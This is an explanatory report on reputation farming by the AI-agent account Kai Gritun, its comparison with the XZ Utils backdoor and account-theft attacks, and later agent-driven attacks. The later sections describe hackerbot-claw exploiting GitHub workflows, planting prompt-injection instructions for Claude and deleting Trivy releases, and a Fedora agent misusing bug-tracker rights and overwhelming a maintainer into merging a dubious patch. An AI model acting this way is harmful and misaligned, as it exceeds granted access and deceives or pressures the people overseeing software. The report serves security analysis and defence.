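The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, warned maintainers about reputation farming in June 2024. Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, reported that accounts with no role in a project were commenting on its long-closed pull requests, or approving them again. The approvals had no effect because the maintainers had already made their decision. But each one added an entry to the account's activity feed, so a visitor might think that a famous project relied on the account's owner as a reviewer.

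Gooding (2024) reported OpenSSF's warning for Socket in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, about 20 months before she wrote about Kai Gritun. She defined reputation farming as artificially inflating one's standing in a community by manipulating interactions and contributions, and objected that it misleads others about what a person has done and knows. She thought it could be the first stage of a social engineering attack, in which someone gains access by deceiving people, but OpenSSF had not seen it lead to one.

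A few days later, Solar Designer (2024) relayed another trick in a reply under the same title on a security mailing list. Linux developers send each other changes by email, and GitHub holds only a copy of their code. On 31 March 2024, someone emailed Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, asking him to accept some changes. About two hours later, a stranger opened a pull request on GitHub with the identical commit. When Torvalds accepted the emailed version and the GitHub copy updated, GitHub marked the stranger's request as merged because it contained the same commit. It then looked as if Torvalds had accepted the stranger's work, although the stranger had not written the code.

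Other people have faked signals for more tangible rewards. Some sell GitHub stars from large numbers of accounts they control. The buyer gets a repository that looks popular, which can attract users and, for a start-up, investors. Hacktoberfest, an annual event that the cloud company DigitalOcean began in 2014, for years gave a T-shirt to anyone who opened a few pull requests in October. In 2020 so many people sent trivial changes to get the shirt, such as adding a word to a project's introduction, that the organisers restricted the event to projects that had opted in.

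In early 2024 a scheme called tea.xyz promised cryptocurrency tokens to open-source projects. People unconnected to these projects sent them pull requests that would have registered the senders as owners, hoping to collect the tokens. Gooding also mentions job seekers who flooded Express.js, a popular JavaScript project, with worthless pull requests that February because they wanted to look like contributors to a project employers would recognise.

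These people did nothing useful for the projects whose names they used. Kai Gritun's known fixes worked, but Socket still applied the term "reputation farming" to the account.

### Socket's argument

Socket inferred the motive from the account's pattern of work. The account forked many popular repositories within days of its creation. It sent changes to projects that a lot of other software depends on, with a single change for nearly every project, so its profile soon linked Kai Gritun to many well-known names. It then cited merged work when it wrote to a maintainer, while its website sold help with OpenClaw. Socket concluded that the account was building trust that its owner could convert into "influence or revenue", as quoted by CSO Online. Whether this agent had malicious instructions was "almost beside the point", because anyone who runs an agent has the same incentive.

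The forks add little to this argument, since the account needed them to send its pull requests. The choice of famous projects is better evidence. In the discussion that cwebber started, one developer thought farming would explain why no automated pull requests had reached their own, less attractive projects. But popular projects also have more users to report bugs, so an agent could have chosen them because it would find plenty to fix there.

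Small projects get such contributions too. Simon DeDeo, a professor who helps with a small open-source project, described a case on the forum LessWrong. He and the project's maintainer had used Claude to find easy ways to make the software faster, and DeDeo had reported these as issues without writing the code. A newcomer promptly sent clean pull requests for the main ones. The newcomer's messages seemed to be entirely AI-generated, and their earlier pull requests had gone to unrelated projects, including one for managing festival events. DeDeo wondered whether a person was using AI to "karma farm" for a job application or something stranger, or whether an AI was acting alone.

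Someone replied that all open-source projects are like this now, and that any report that diagnoses a problem and suggests a fix without implementing it attracts coding agents. The Cloudflare bug fits this description because a public analysis had already given the corrected code. An agent told to find easy bugs could have picked this one without regard to Cloudflare's reputation.

The thin spread of the account's work is harder to explain away, because it is unusual to send one change each to nearly ninety projects in a fortnight. A JavaScript programmer may well depend on ninety packages, but is unlikely to run into a bug in every one of them in two weeks. Contributing to a project only once is normal in itself. In *Your First Pull Request Used to Be a Coin Flip*, dparkmit (2026) had Claude analyse about 143,000 pull requests from outsiders to 18 large open-source AI projects. The most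 common result for people who got anything merged was one merge, and only about one in six got a second.

The spread also suggests whom the account was trying to impress. In dparkmit's data, at most one in 80 contributors with a merged request ever received write access, and those who did had usually merged well over ten requests. Someone who wanted power inside a project would do better to keep contributing to it. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed also gave little weight to an active profile when they judged a newcomer's AI-written change. Even fewer, 21%, said a stated intention to contribute more or become a maintainer would influence them strongly. A long list of well-known projects is more useful for impressing people who will not read the code, such as customers.

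Socket has less evidence linking the merged work to the paid services. The email to Lawson is the only known text in which Kai Gritun cites its merges, and it is not known to have asked for money. One can reasonably suspect that the merges were meant to help sales, but nobody has shown that the website mentioned them.

Socket also has a commercial interest, because a story about agents that win maintainers' trust helps sell its protection against supply-chain attacks. That is a reason to look closely at the motive it inferred from its counts, though not to doubt the counts themselves. Eugene Neelou, the outside specialist in CSO Online's article, also works for a company that sells security products. He argued that once people can automate both contributions and reputation, attackers will turn from a project's code to the way it makes decisions. He recommended machine-checkable records of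 where each change came from and which rules it met. This is close to his own work, since he also leads an industry project on security for AI agents. He was discussing the general danger and added no evidence about what Kai Gritun's operator wanted.

### Marketing, a CV or an experiment

A simpler explanation is that Kai Gritun was a freelance business advertising itself. Freelance programmers have long fixed bugs in well-known projects and mentioned it to clients, which is honest if the work is theirs. Advertising would explain the website, the payment options and the friendly email, but it explains the choice of projects less well. A customer who wants help with OpenClaw would care most about work on OpenClaw, and the account sent most of its pull requests to other projects. Perhaps the operator also hoped to sell the agent's programming, in which case a varied list of merges would be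 a better advertisement.

dparkmit, who ran the survey of AI projects, provides a useful comparison. A former product manager at Facebook with a seven-year gap in their career after a stroke, dparkmit openly wanted "to build a credential" that recruiters might notice. They used the survey to find projects that were likely to merge a stranger's work, and settled on Dify, a platform for building AI applications. dparkmit, in *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, reports 19 merged pull requests there in 25 days. A program checked for new issues every 30 minutes, and Claude prepared fixes for the promising ones.

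That sounds a lot like farming, but dparkmit opened every pull request personally and describes reproducing the bugs to take screenshots before and after the fix. They first tried another project, LiteLLM, where nobody reviewed their requests, then concentrated on Dify, which they also used to build applications. When one of their merged requests turned out to contain a false claim, they published a correction. Unlike the maintainers who dealt with Kai Gritun, those who dealt with dparkmit could find out who was responsible and why that person was contributing.

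Some people want credit with much less effort. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes a contributor whose GitHub profile had been almost empty from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier. This person sent his project three pull requests that corrected spelling and grammar in comments, the notes that programmers leave for each other in code. Claude, listed as co-author, had made the changes, which were all correct and harmless. But the code also contained plenty of notes marking unfinished work, and Neil wondered why anyone would fix typos instead. He decided that the requests "weren't about our project at all" and closed them without comment. He admits this may have been unreasonable, but he did not want the project's list of contributors to become a reward for asking a robot to fix typos.

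Neil objected to the contributor's purpose, which he had to guess, and not to concealment, since the commits named Claude. Like Neil's contributor, Kai Gritun had almost no history before a sudden burst of small fixes, but its fixes changed how programs behaved, and some addressed problems that users had reported. Building an ordinary CV is an unlikely motive, because a job applicant needs credit in their own name, and Kai Gritun's email attributed the work to an AI.

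The operator may also have been experimenting. MJ Rathbun's operator gave that explanation in the same month, and others were experimenting too. Willison recalls that AI Village, a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals in public, bothered prominent open-source figures with unrequested "acts of kindness" in December 2025. *Speedrunning Open Source* describes how its author automated their own contributions, partly to see what being a contributor is now like, and asks whether this was making matters worse for maintainers.

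Someone testing only whether an agent can fix bugs does not need to submit the fixes. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) describes finding a fork of his project in which an agent had tried to fix every open issue. The fork's owner never submitted the changes, and de Icaza supposed that the owner was just experimenting. Kai Gritun's operator did submit changes, so any experiment would have been about whether maintainers accept such work or whether an agent can make a living from it. An agent would need a reputation to make a living, so the second kind of experiment would include reputation farming.

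### What would settle it

The agent's instructions would be the best evidence. Instructions to look for popular repositories, or to collect as many merges as possible, would almost settle the question. If the agent was instructed only to fix bugs, its work on well-known projects could be a side effect. However, a deceptive operator could publish false instructions.

A complete list of the 95 repositories would help too. Public reports name only a handful, naturally the well-known ones. If most of the others were obscure, the account was probably looking for easy bugs wherever it could find them. Socket's reading would be much stronger if nearly all of them were famous and the account had passed over equally easy bugs in less popular projects.

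It would also help to know whether the operator used any of this software. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) plans to spend his reviewing time on people who use the projects he helps maintain. People who use a program have their own reason to want it fixed. For example, dparkmit found one of the Dify bugs when the program rejected a valid key during setup. Kai Gritun's fixes for ESLint Plugin Unicorn and, most likely, Cloudflare dealt with problems that other people had reported, and there is no sign that the operator had run into either problem. This counts only mildly against the account, because volunteers have always fixed bugs that other people reported.

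The operator's later behaviour might have revealed more about the motive. A business would probably show the merges to customers, a job seeker would include them in an application, and an experimenter would publish the results. Someone seeking influence would eventually ask a project for more responsibility. Socket published its post within two weeks of the account's creation, which left little time for any of this, and the publicity may have changed the operator's plans. No write-up by the operator has appeared in the ten months since, which makes a research experiment less likely, though a private one remains possible.

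A commercial motive is the most likely on the available evidence, because only that explains the website. But this doesn't rule out reputation farming, since the operator may have farmed a reputation to get customers.

### Does useful work count as farming?

The obvious objection to Socket's label is that the fixes were real. Unlike an approval on a long-closed pull request, a merged fix shows that the account could produce code a maintainer would accept, and to that extent it had earned its reputation. Wanting credit is also common among open-source contributors, and if that motive made a contribution fake, many good ones would be fake. Neil himself calls successful contributions "a kind of currency" and says that recruiters use them to find candidates.

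Maintainers can test code, but they can only guess at motives, and guesses based on volume can be badly wrong. *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks* (2026) describes how a maintainer used AI to work through a backlog in modules for the programming language Perl, many of them relied on by a lot of other software. Some people saw the number of pull requests and assumed that nobody had checked the code. Packagers for Gentoo, a version of Linux, nearly banned the maintainer's modules. The maintainer asked critics to look at the public changes, test results and review comments and point out anything wrong. That is a fair request, but it is easier to grant to someone who already looks after the modules and will have to deal with any mistakes than to a two-week-old account.

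But people who see a merged pull request tend to assume that the code works and also that whoever wrote it understood the project, cared enough to fix it and might be there if the fix causes trouble. Gooding's 2024 objection that farming misleads others about a person's expertise can therefore apply to correct code too. Kai Gritun's GitHub profile did not mention an AI, so a visitor would naturally have credited a person with the knowledge and effort behind the fixes.

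The wish for credit can also affect which work gets done. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a discussion on the forum of the software company Modular, one outside contributor said that agents let them "game the system". People rank higher the more commits they make, so an agent can take its operator to the top by sending many tiny pull requests that may do nothing for the project but still need a reviewer. Lamb says that he used to give newcomers priority, partly because helping them learn was an investment in the community. That investment is wasted on an agent that never comes back, although dparkmit's figures suggest that most human newcomers don't come back either.

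The ESLint Plugin Unicorn change shows why neither answer is fully satisfying. It was correct, and Sorhus was free to refuse it, but it took up his time and probably helped few people. Nobody would call it farming if the account had done nothing else.

The label fits the two weeks as a whole much better. An operator who only wanted to improve software would have had little reason to spread 103 requests over 95 projects, since staying with a few would have let the agent fix harder problems. The spread makes much more sense if the operator was selling a service and needed to become known. So Socket was probably right that the account was farming a reputation, in the sense that the main purpose of the work was to look trustworthy. Socket's own 2024 definition fits less well, because it required the reputation to be artificial and the merges were genuine. The misleading part was what people would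 assume about who had done the work.

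## How far does the comparison with the XZ Utils attack hold?

Socket compared Kai Gritun to the XZ Utils attacker because both started out as unknown accounts sending small, useful changes. The attacker used the trust gained this way to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. Kai Gritun's public record shows nothing close to that, so the comparison is mostly about what such an account could do later.

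### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free tools for compressing files. Many basic parts of Linux use it, including programs that install other software. Lasse Collin, who helped design its file format between 2005 and 2008, maintained the project in his spare time with little help.

On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project's mailing list a harmless file of settings for code editors. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what followed through public emails and commits. Jia Tan sent more patches (proposed changes), and Collin merged the first in February 2022. In April a "Jigar Kumar" began complaining on the list that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long to be merged, although Collin had already accepted four. A "Dennis Ens" joined in during May. Collin explained that long-term mental health problems had limited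 what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy, but wrote that "the community desires more" and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

Cox thinks Kumar and Ens were probably fake identities, meant to pressure Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. Many of the email addresses involved have never turned up anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches.

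By 30 December 2022 Jia Tan was merging commits into XZ directly, and in March 2023 they built their first release. They also became the XZ contact for OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests important open-source programs for faults by feeding them unusual input. In July they asked OSS-Fuzz to test XZ without a feature that the backdoor later depended on. Google's system automatically labelled the request as ready to merge because it came from a listed maintainer of XZ, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*.

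Jia Tan added the backdoor on 23 February 2024, hidden in files that looked like ordinary test data. They published a release containing it the next day, then urged Linux distributions, the projects that package Linux for users, to adopt it. On the systems it targeted, the backdoor interfered with SSH, the usual way to log in to a remote server. Anyone who held the attacker's secret key could run any command on the server without logging in.

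Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor largely by luck. He noticed that SSH logins on a development version of Debian, a Linux distribution, were using a lot of processor time. In his test, a login attempt took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). By then the two affected releases had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor.

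### How long did it take to get commit access?

Socket's post says that Jia Tan contributed for more than two years before getting commit access, but the true figure is about 14 months. According to Cox, Jia Tan certainly had access by 30 December 2022, and Lins and colleagues date the first commit that Jia Tan merged alone to the same month. Przymus and Durieux say Jia Tan made a release on 13 December, so Jia Tan may have had access slightly earlier. Socket may have confused the time before commit access with the nearly 28 months between the first patch and the backdoor.

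The correction strengthens Socket's warning. CSO Online pointed out that trust normally takes a long time to build, which gives projects some protection against bad actors. In XZ's case that protection lasted little more than a year, and Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer after eight months.

Socket also described Jia Tan as working on a single project. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan in several GitHub projects. In November 2021, for example, they replaced a function with a less secure one in a change merged into libarchive, another compression project. Lins and colleagues could not tell whether this was related to the backdoor. Most of the work did go to XZ, where a tool for analysing commit histories found 449 commits under Jia Tan's name, according to defected's *The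 XZ Utils backdoor*.

### Jia Tan and Kai Gritun side by side

| | Jia Tan | Kai Gritun |
|---|---|---|
| Time until exposure | 29 months from the first patch | At most 13 days from registration |
| Projects | Several, but mainly XZ | 95 repositories |
| Depth | 449 commits in XZ, plus reviews, releases and help for users | A single pull request in at least 87 of the repositories |
| Pressure on maintainers | Weeks of complaints, probably from fake accounts | None known, but at least one uninvited offer of help |
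| Rights gained | Commit access, releases, control of the project's web page | None reported |
| Intent | To plant a backdoor | Unknown, probably commercial |
| Harm | Two backdoored releases and years of commits to recheck, but no known break-ins | Reviewers' time |

*Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* divides the XZ attack into a period of legitimate contributions, a longer period in which Jia Tan gained control, and the planting of the backdoor. Kai Gritun's known conduct resembles only the legitimate contributions.

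An account as new as Kai Gritun's could hardly have got further toward an attack like the one on XZ. According to Cox, two weeks after first writing to the XZ list, Jia Tan had sent it one settings file and had given nobody a reason to worry. Przymus and Durieux report that only eight of Jia Tan's 449 commits were malicious, all from 2024. Kai Gritun's harmless code therefore doesn't rule out a malicious plan, but it isn't evidence of one either, because honest contributors also send harmless code.

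The cases differ most in how well the maintainers knew the contributor. After the attack, Collin went through Jia Tan's commits month by month and published his notes on the Tukaani website, the home of XZ. Most entries just say "OK", but the notes also describe a close working relationship. The two discussed changes in a chat and sometimes agreed to record a commit in the other's name. Collin fixed a memory leak in one of Jia Tan's tests. He disliked some additions that Jia Tan wanted, but wrote, "He kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in."

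Jia Tan also took over chores. Przymus and Durieux found that Jia Tan announced releases, answered users' questions and handled translations, and was more active in dealing with users than Collin. When the project moved to GitHub, Jia Tan set it up there. In Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin states that Jia Tan had access only to what was hosted on GitHub, while Collin alone controlled the project's older website and repositories. The GitHub access was enough to publish the backdoored releases.

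Sindre Sorhus, by comparison, had one exchange with Kai Gritun about one rule in ESLint Plugin Unicorn. The exchange gave him some reason to think the account could fix a small bug and take criticism, but no reason to share control of the project with it.

People have also tried to become maintainers without first earning trust. Shortly after the XZ attack, the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts many JavaScript projects, received a series of similar emails under different names. The emails urged it to update a popular project to fix unspecified vulnerabilities and asked it to make the sender or senders maintainers. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam write in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* that these people had little earlier involvement in the project and that none of them got access. They say that a maintainer's powers require "a higher level of earned trust". The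 foundation noticed a similar pattern in two other JavaScript projects that it doesn't host.

Their list of warning signs includes requests from unknown people to become maintainers, endorsements from other unknown people, and friendly but persistent pursuit of a maintainer. Kai Gritun's email to Nolan Lawson was friendly and uninvited, but it offered only to work on reported problems, and there is no record of a second one. The email is still the part of the account's behaviour most like the XZ case, because Collin came to rely on Jia Tan partly through help given off the mailing list. If Lawson had accepted the offer, he might have begun a long collaboration with someone he knew nothing about.

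### Could an agent do this in many projects at once?

Socket's argument works better as a warning about future attackers than as a description of Kai Gritun. Jia Tan spent 29 months, mostly on one project, and the attack failed because Freund noticed a half-second delay. Few attackers can risk that much work on one target. Someone with AI agents could start contributing to dozens of projects, continue in all of them for little more than the cost of running the models, and give up wherever the maintainers seemed careful. Only one attempt would have to succeed, and the attacker wouldn't need to choose the target in advance, because the agents would find out which maintainers were tired, grateful for help and quick to merge.

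If an account had merges in 22 projects, the most that Socket's figures suggest for Kai Gritun, and a one-in-80 chance of write access in each, the upper limit in dparkmit's data, its chance of getting that access somewhere would be about one in four. But the people who gained write access had usually kept returning to the same project. For an account that gets one merge and never returns, the chance in each project is presumably close to zero, so repeating this across 22 or even 95 projects would make little difference.

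If the findings of Gomez Tejeiro and colleagues apply here, the merges also do not add up to a general reputation that maintainers act on. Collin gave Jia Tan access because of Jia Tan's work on XZ, and a list of merges elsewhere could not have replaced that work. Kai Gritun's 95 one-off contributions are therefore closer to introductions, nearly all of which it failed to follow up, than to partly completed XZ attacks.

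Trust did carry over to another project once Jia Tan had a formal position. OSS-Fuzz accepted their request because they were a maintainer of XZ. Collin later sent the Linux kernel developers a change that listed Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's XZ code. Cox sees no sign that Collin meant harm, but thinks the listing would have helped Jia Tan later. An agent that became a maintainer of even one small project could benefit in the same way.

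An agent could do much of the work that got Jia Tan to that point. Przymus and Durieux found that more of Jia Tan's changes were to documentation and translations than to program code. Jia Tan used a grammar checker to find mistakes, and probably translated automatically into languages they did not know. These jobs attract little scrutiny and keep an account visibly active. Language models are good at them, and Przymus and Durieux expect that using models would lower an attacker's costs. Models can also write complaints from invented users at almost no cost. Reviewing other people's code and answering questions takes more understanding, but a current agent can do much of that too.

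An agent can't make a maintainer decide sooner. Collin took more than a year, despite the complaints. The agent's advantage is that waiting takes its operator very little effort, so waiting a year in fifty projects is not much harder than in one. But the operator has to keep the agents consistent throughout. An agent that contradicts what it said eight months earlier, or that answers as "MJ Rathbun" when talking about its own operator, would give itself away to someone who had worked with it closely.

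Working on many projects also makes an account easier to notice. Jia Tan stayed with a quiet project that had about ten active people in its chat channel. Kai Gritun contacted so many projects that a security company was writing about it within two weeks. An attacker could divide the work among accounts with one or two projects each, so that no profile looked unusual. But no account would then have the long list of famous projects that made Kai Gritun's profile impressive. An agent operation modelled on the XZ attack would therefore look very different from Kai Gritun's, with many unremarkable accounts that each stay with one or two projects.

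### The argument on LWN in September 2025

Five months before Kai Gritun appeared, readers of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, argued over whether language models could carry out an attack like the one on XZ. They were responding to a FastCode article that LWN's *Brief items* had quoted at length. The article asked how a maintainer could tell a helpful contributor "with months of solid commits" from a persona generated by a model, or real complaints from an automated pressure campaign. It argued that volunteers have neither the time nor the tools to find out. Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem* gave the same warning.

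Several LWN readers thought this was nonsense. valderman (2025), in *"AI" alarmism*, doubted that a model could produce even one solid commit, let alone months of them. In a discussion that began with HenrikH's *silly premise* (2025), wtarreau, who had seen many AI-written reports, said people recognised them quickly because the senders almost never answered questions about the context.

Those objections are less convincing now. The change to ESLint Plugin Unicorn was a solid commit by most standards, though it needed corrections, and the account answered Sorhus's questions to his satisfaction. Coding models have also improved a great deal since then. In *Six degrees of separation*, johnfrombluff (2025) called the FastCode article sensationalist but warned that people might soon be unable to recognise code and emails written by a model. He suggested a web of trust, in which people who know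 each other vouch for one another.

HenrikH made a better argument, that the XZ attacker succeeded by getting a maintainer's rights and it didn't matter whether their code could have passed a review. jafd replied that the right to make releases was what counted, because part of the attack was only in the release files and anyone who built XZ from the repository escaped it. zwol answered that most of the malicious code was in the repository, disguised as test data. zwol thought the attack could have worked just as well with all of it there, because the maintainer was overworked and delighted to have any help.

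They disagreed about which right mattered most, but on either account the attacker needed a position of trust, and Kai Gritun had none. wtarreau had also predicted that once bots could hold a conversation about a review, they could also do the reviewing. Review by bots may help against malicious requests from strangers. It would have helped less against Jia Tan, unless the project had also checked its own maintainers' commits and compared each release with the repository.

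chris_se (2025), in the same thread as valderman, agreed that models were "very far away" from carrying out such an attack but described how a person could use them for one. The attacker would flood a project with poor contributions whose faults were not obvious, so that the maintainers spent their time rejecting them. A skilled human would then turn up and help clear the queue, and the grateful maintainers would make this person a co-maintainer. After that the attacker would increase the flood to distract everyone while the malicious code went in.

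This plan needs an exhausted maintainer, but it doesn't need a model that can write good code or keep up a friendship for a year. The people behind Kumar and Ens tried to exhaust the XZ Utils maintainer in 2022 with a handful of emails. There is no evidence that anyone has deliberately used agents to do this. But agents with no hostile purpose are already adding to maintainers' workload, as OpenClaw's own maintainers found, and this makes an offer of help more tempting. Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests, though harmless, could therefore make an XZ-style attack slightly easier for somebody else.

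### Why earn trust when you can steal it?

A more basic objection to Socket's comparison is that attackers don't have to become maintainers of a popular package to reach its users if they can take over an existing maintainer's account. Two large attacks, one before Kai Gritun appeared and one after, worked this way.

The attackers behind Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that spread through npm in September 2025, did not need to contribute useful code to anyone's project. They began with an email that looked like a security alert from npm and tricked a developer into giving away their login details, according to Trend Micro, a security company. They then used the developer's account to publish an infected package. On each computer that installed it, the program looked for passwords and access keys. NCSC New Zealand's *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) describes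 how, if the program found a developer's npm credentials, it logged in as that developer and infected their packages too. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, gives the number of affected packages as over 500. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft*, which reports a second wave, gives over 700 for the first.

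The attack on Axios, a library that JavaScript programs use to exchange data over the web, came about six weeks after Socket's post. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) puts the library's use at over 100 million downloads a week and attributes the attack to a financially motivated group linked to North Korea.

Solar Designer's *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) includes the lead maintainer's account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a workspace on Slack, a team chat service. The workspace had the company's branding, links to its posts, and what he took to be fake profiles of its staff and of other open-source maintainers. The attackers then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message saying that something on his computer was out of date. He installed what he thought was an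 update, which gave them control of the computer and his npm login.

The attackers published two malicious versions of Axios on 31 March 2026. Users reported the problem within about 40 minutes, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. npm removed the versions after roughly three hours. At an even download rate, people would have downloaded Axios about 1.8 million times in that period, though an unknown share of those downloads would have been older, clean versions.

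The attackers began targeting the maintainer about two weeks before they published the malicious versions, and Kai Gritun was active for about as long before Socket exposed it. In that time, the attackers gained the ability to send code to millions of computers, while Kai Gritun got a few small fixes accepted. This suggests that, for someone who only wants to do damage, targeting an existing maintainer works better than opening 95 pull requests. Lins and colleagues similarly note that bribery could become cheaper than building up a new maintainer from nothing. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* concluded that the attacker would have picked another route if the one through XZ had been closed.

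AI can also help with theft. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks said a language model wrote Shai-Hulud's malicious script, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Models can also write convincing invitations and fill a fake workspace with plausible conversation. Attackers therefore won't necessarily choose to build trust slowly just because AI makes it easier, since AI is making theft easier too.

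Socket's defenders can reply that a stolen account usually doesn't stay useful for long, because its real owner can raise the alarm and colleagues may notice odd behavior. Another Axios collaborator contacted npm while the attackers were still deleting reports. Nobody could report a stolen account at XZ, because Jia Tan was the account's rightful user. Jia Tan had commit access for about 15 months, and the first backdoored release was available for nearly five weeks before Freund's warning. Stronger logins protect against theft but not against a maintainer who was dishonest from the start. An attacker who wants quiet access to carefully chosen servers, as the XZ attacker apparently did, may still find it worthwhile to build trust slowly.

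A farmed reputation could also make theft easier. The people who attacked Axios had to invent colleagues and maintainers to gain one man's trust. An account with real merges in projects he knew would have been a better disguise than a made-up profile, and Kai Gritun's email to Lawson already used merged work as an introduction. Someone with worse intentions could send the same email and suggest a call or attach a file, without asking for commit access. That is probably the fastest way to do serious harm with a reputation built on two weeks of small fixes, though nothing suggests that Kai Gritun's operator tried it.

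## Have AI agents since tried to get bad code accepted?

About two weeks after Socket's post, an AI agent began using pull requests to break into projects. Two more cases became known by August, one at Fedora, a widely used Linux distribution, and one in a British government test. The agents started with very different amounts of trust. One worked under an unknown name, one used the account of a contributor with ten years of history, and one invented people to vouch for its code.

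### hackerbot-claw

A project's automatic checks run before a maintainer has looked at a pull request, so the maintainer's judgement does not protect them. On GitHub, these checks are part of workflows, which are automated jobs that may also add labels or post a comment. Some workflows can read the project's stored passwords and keys, and some can change its repository. If a workflow contains a certain kind of mistake, text in a stranger's pull request can run as a command with all of the workflow's permissions, even if nobody merges the pull request.

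A GitHub account called hackerbot-claw went looking for such mistakes. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, it opened 16 pull requests and two issues and wrote eight comments in nine repositories belonging to six organisations. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, takes these figures from the account's activity log, which remained available after the account was gone. The three work for one of the targets, Datadog, which sells tools for monitoring computer systems. *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* also lists as targets the programming project RustPython, a popular list of Go software called awesome-go, Aqua Security's security scanner Trivy, and a Microsoft repository.

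The attack on Datadog took about 20 minutes. At 5:26 UTC on 27 February, the account opened a pull request in the repository of a tool that scans configuration files. Seventeen seconds later, a workflow ran the command the account had planted, which failed. The account sent a corrected version 18 minutes after the first, and it worked. Two minutes later, the account had added a commit to Datadog's repository.

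Datadog uses a language model to check incoming pull requests for malicious code. It flagged the first request within 33 seconds, but too late to prevent the second.

The commit was harmless and went to a new side branch named with a robot emoji and a lobster emoji. The account could not have done much more. Datadog's rules require a pull request for every change to a main branch, and they prevent workflows from creating or approving one. They also limit who can alter tags, the markers that identify a project's releases. The workflow had no access to important passwords or keys. Datadog fixed the workflow about 11 hours after the first request.

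About two hours after the first attack, hackerbot-claw tried a different method, prompt injection, which is an attempt to control a language model through text it was only supposed to read. In Datadog's main repository, a workflow uses Claude to read new issues and pass them to the right team, so hackerbot-claw filed two issues containing instructions for Claude. One told Claude to label every open issue as reviewed by hackerbot-claw and to write a "short fun story" about it. The other told Claude to add the account to the list of people responsible for reviewing the code. Claude identified both as manipulation and carried on with its normal task.

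A project can't count on Claude to resist prompt injection. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of success against its Opus 4.6 model. They give 40.7% for Sonnet 4.5, an older model. At Datadog the attack would have achieved little even if Claude had obeyed, because that workflow couldn't change the code either.

Other projects were less well protected. At awesome-go, the attacker spent 18 hours refining the attack before obtaining an access token, a kind of password for software, that let it push commits and merge pull requests. At Trivy, the attacker stole a token and used it 19 minutes later to push commits directly. It then made the repository private, deleted 178 releases and published a suspicious extension for a code editor. The repository also lost more than 32,000 stars. An unknown account took less than a day to gain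 powers that the XZ Utils attacker worked for more than a year to get.

hackerbot-claw said openly that it was an AI. Its GitHub profile claimed that it ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and its prompt injections called it an "autonomous security research agent". Security researchers do probe other people's systems, but they normally ask first, and research does not explain why anyone would delete a project's releases. Datadog's engineers do not identify an operator. They also leave open how far the AI was acting by itself. What it did at Datadog looks like a demonstration or a prank, and what happened at Trivy looks like sabotage, so it is hard to say what its operator wanted.

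A person could have carried out these attacks without an agent. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*, from November 2026, describes a much larger campaign in which attackers used 4,837 stolen accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories. A simple script can send the same request thousands of times, but an agent is more useful when each project has a different weakness and the first attempt needs correcting, as it did at Datadog.

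### The wrong fix in Fedora's installer

Fedora's users report faults on Bugzilla, a website where trusted contributors can change a report's priority, assign it to someone or close it. On 7 April 2026, a contributor's account began changing the severity and priority of a report for no obvious reason. Joe Brockmeier's article for LWN, *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), traces the account's legitimate activity in Bugzilla back to at least 2016, though its owner was never among the most active contributors.

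From 12 May the account regularly assigned itself reports, dozens in all, about software it did not maintain and could not have fixed in Fedora. It also closed reports. Some of its comments only repeated what the user had written. In another, it confidently blamed a user's hardware and recommended installing a driver, which could have caused further trouble.

Meanwhile, two GitHub accounts that appeared to belong to the same agent sent changes to several projects that Fedora and other distributions use. These included an image viewer, an audio tool and a component of the LXQt desktop that gives administration programs extra privileges. Some projects accepted the changes.

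The most serious case involved Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora. The agent submitted a pull request that was supposed to fix a bug that made installation fail. The patch preserved an option passed to the Linux kernel at start-up, which seemed to have nothing to do with the bug. A maintainer objected, and the agent replied with more explanations. According to Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, these "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

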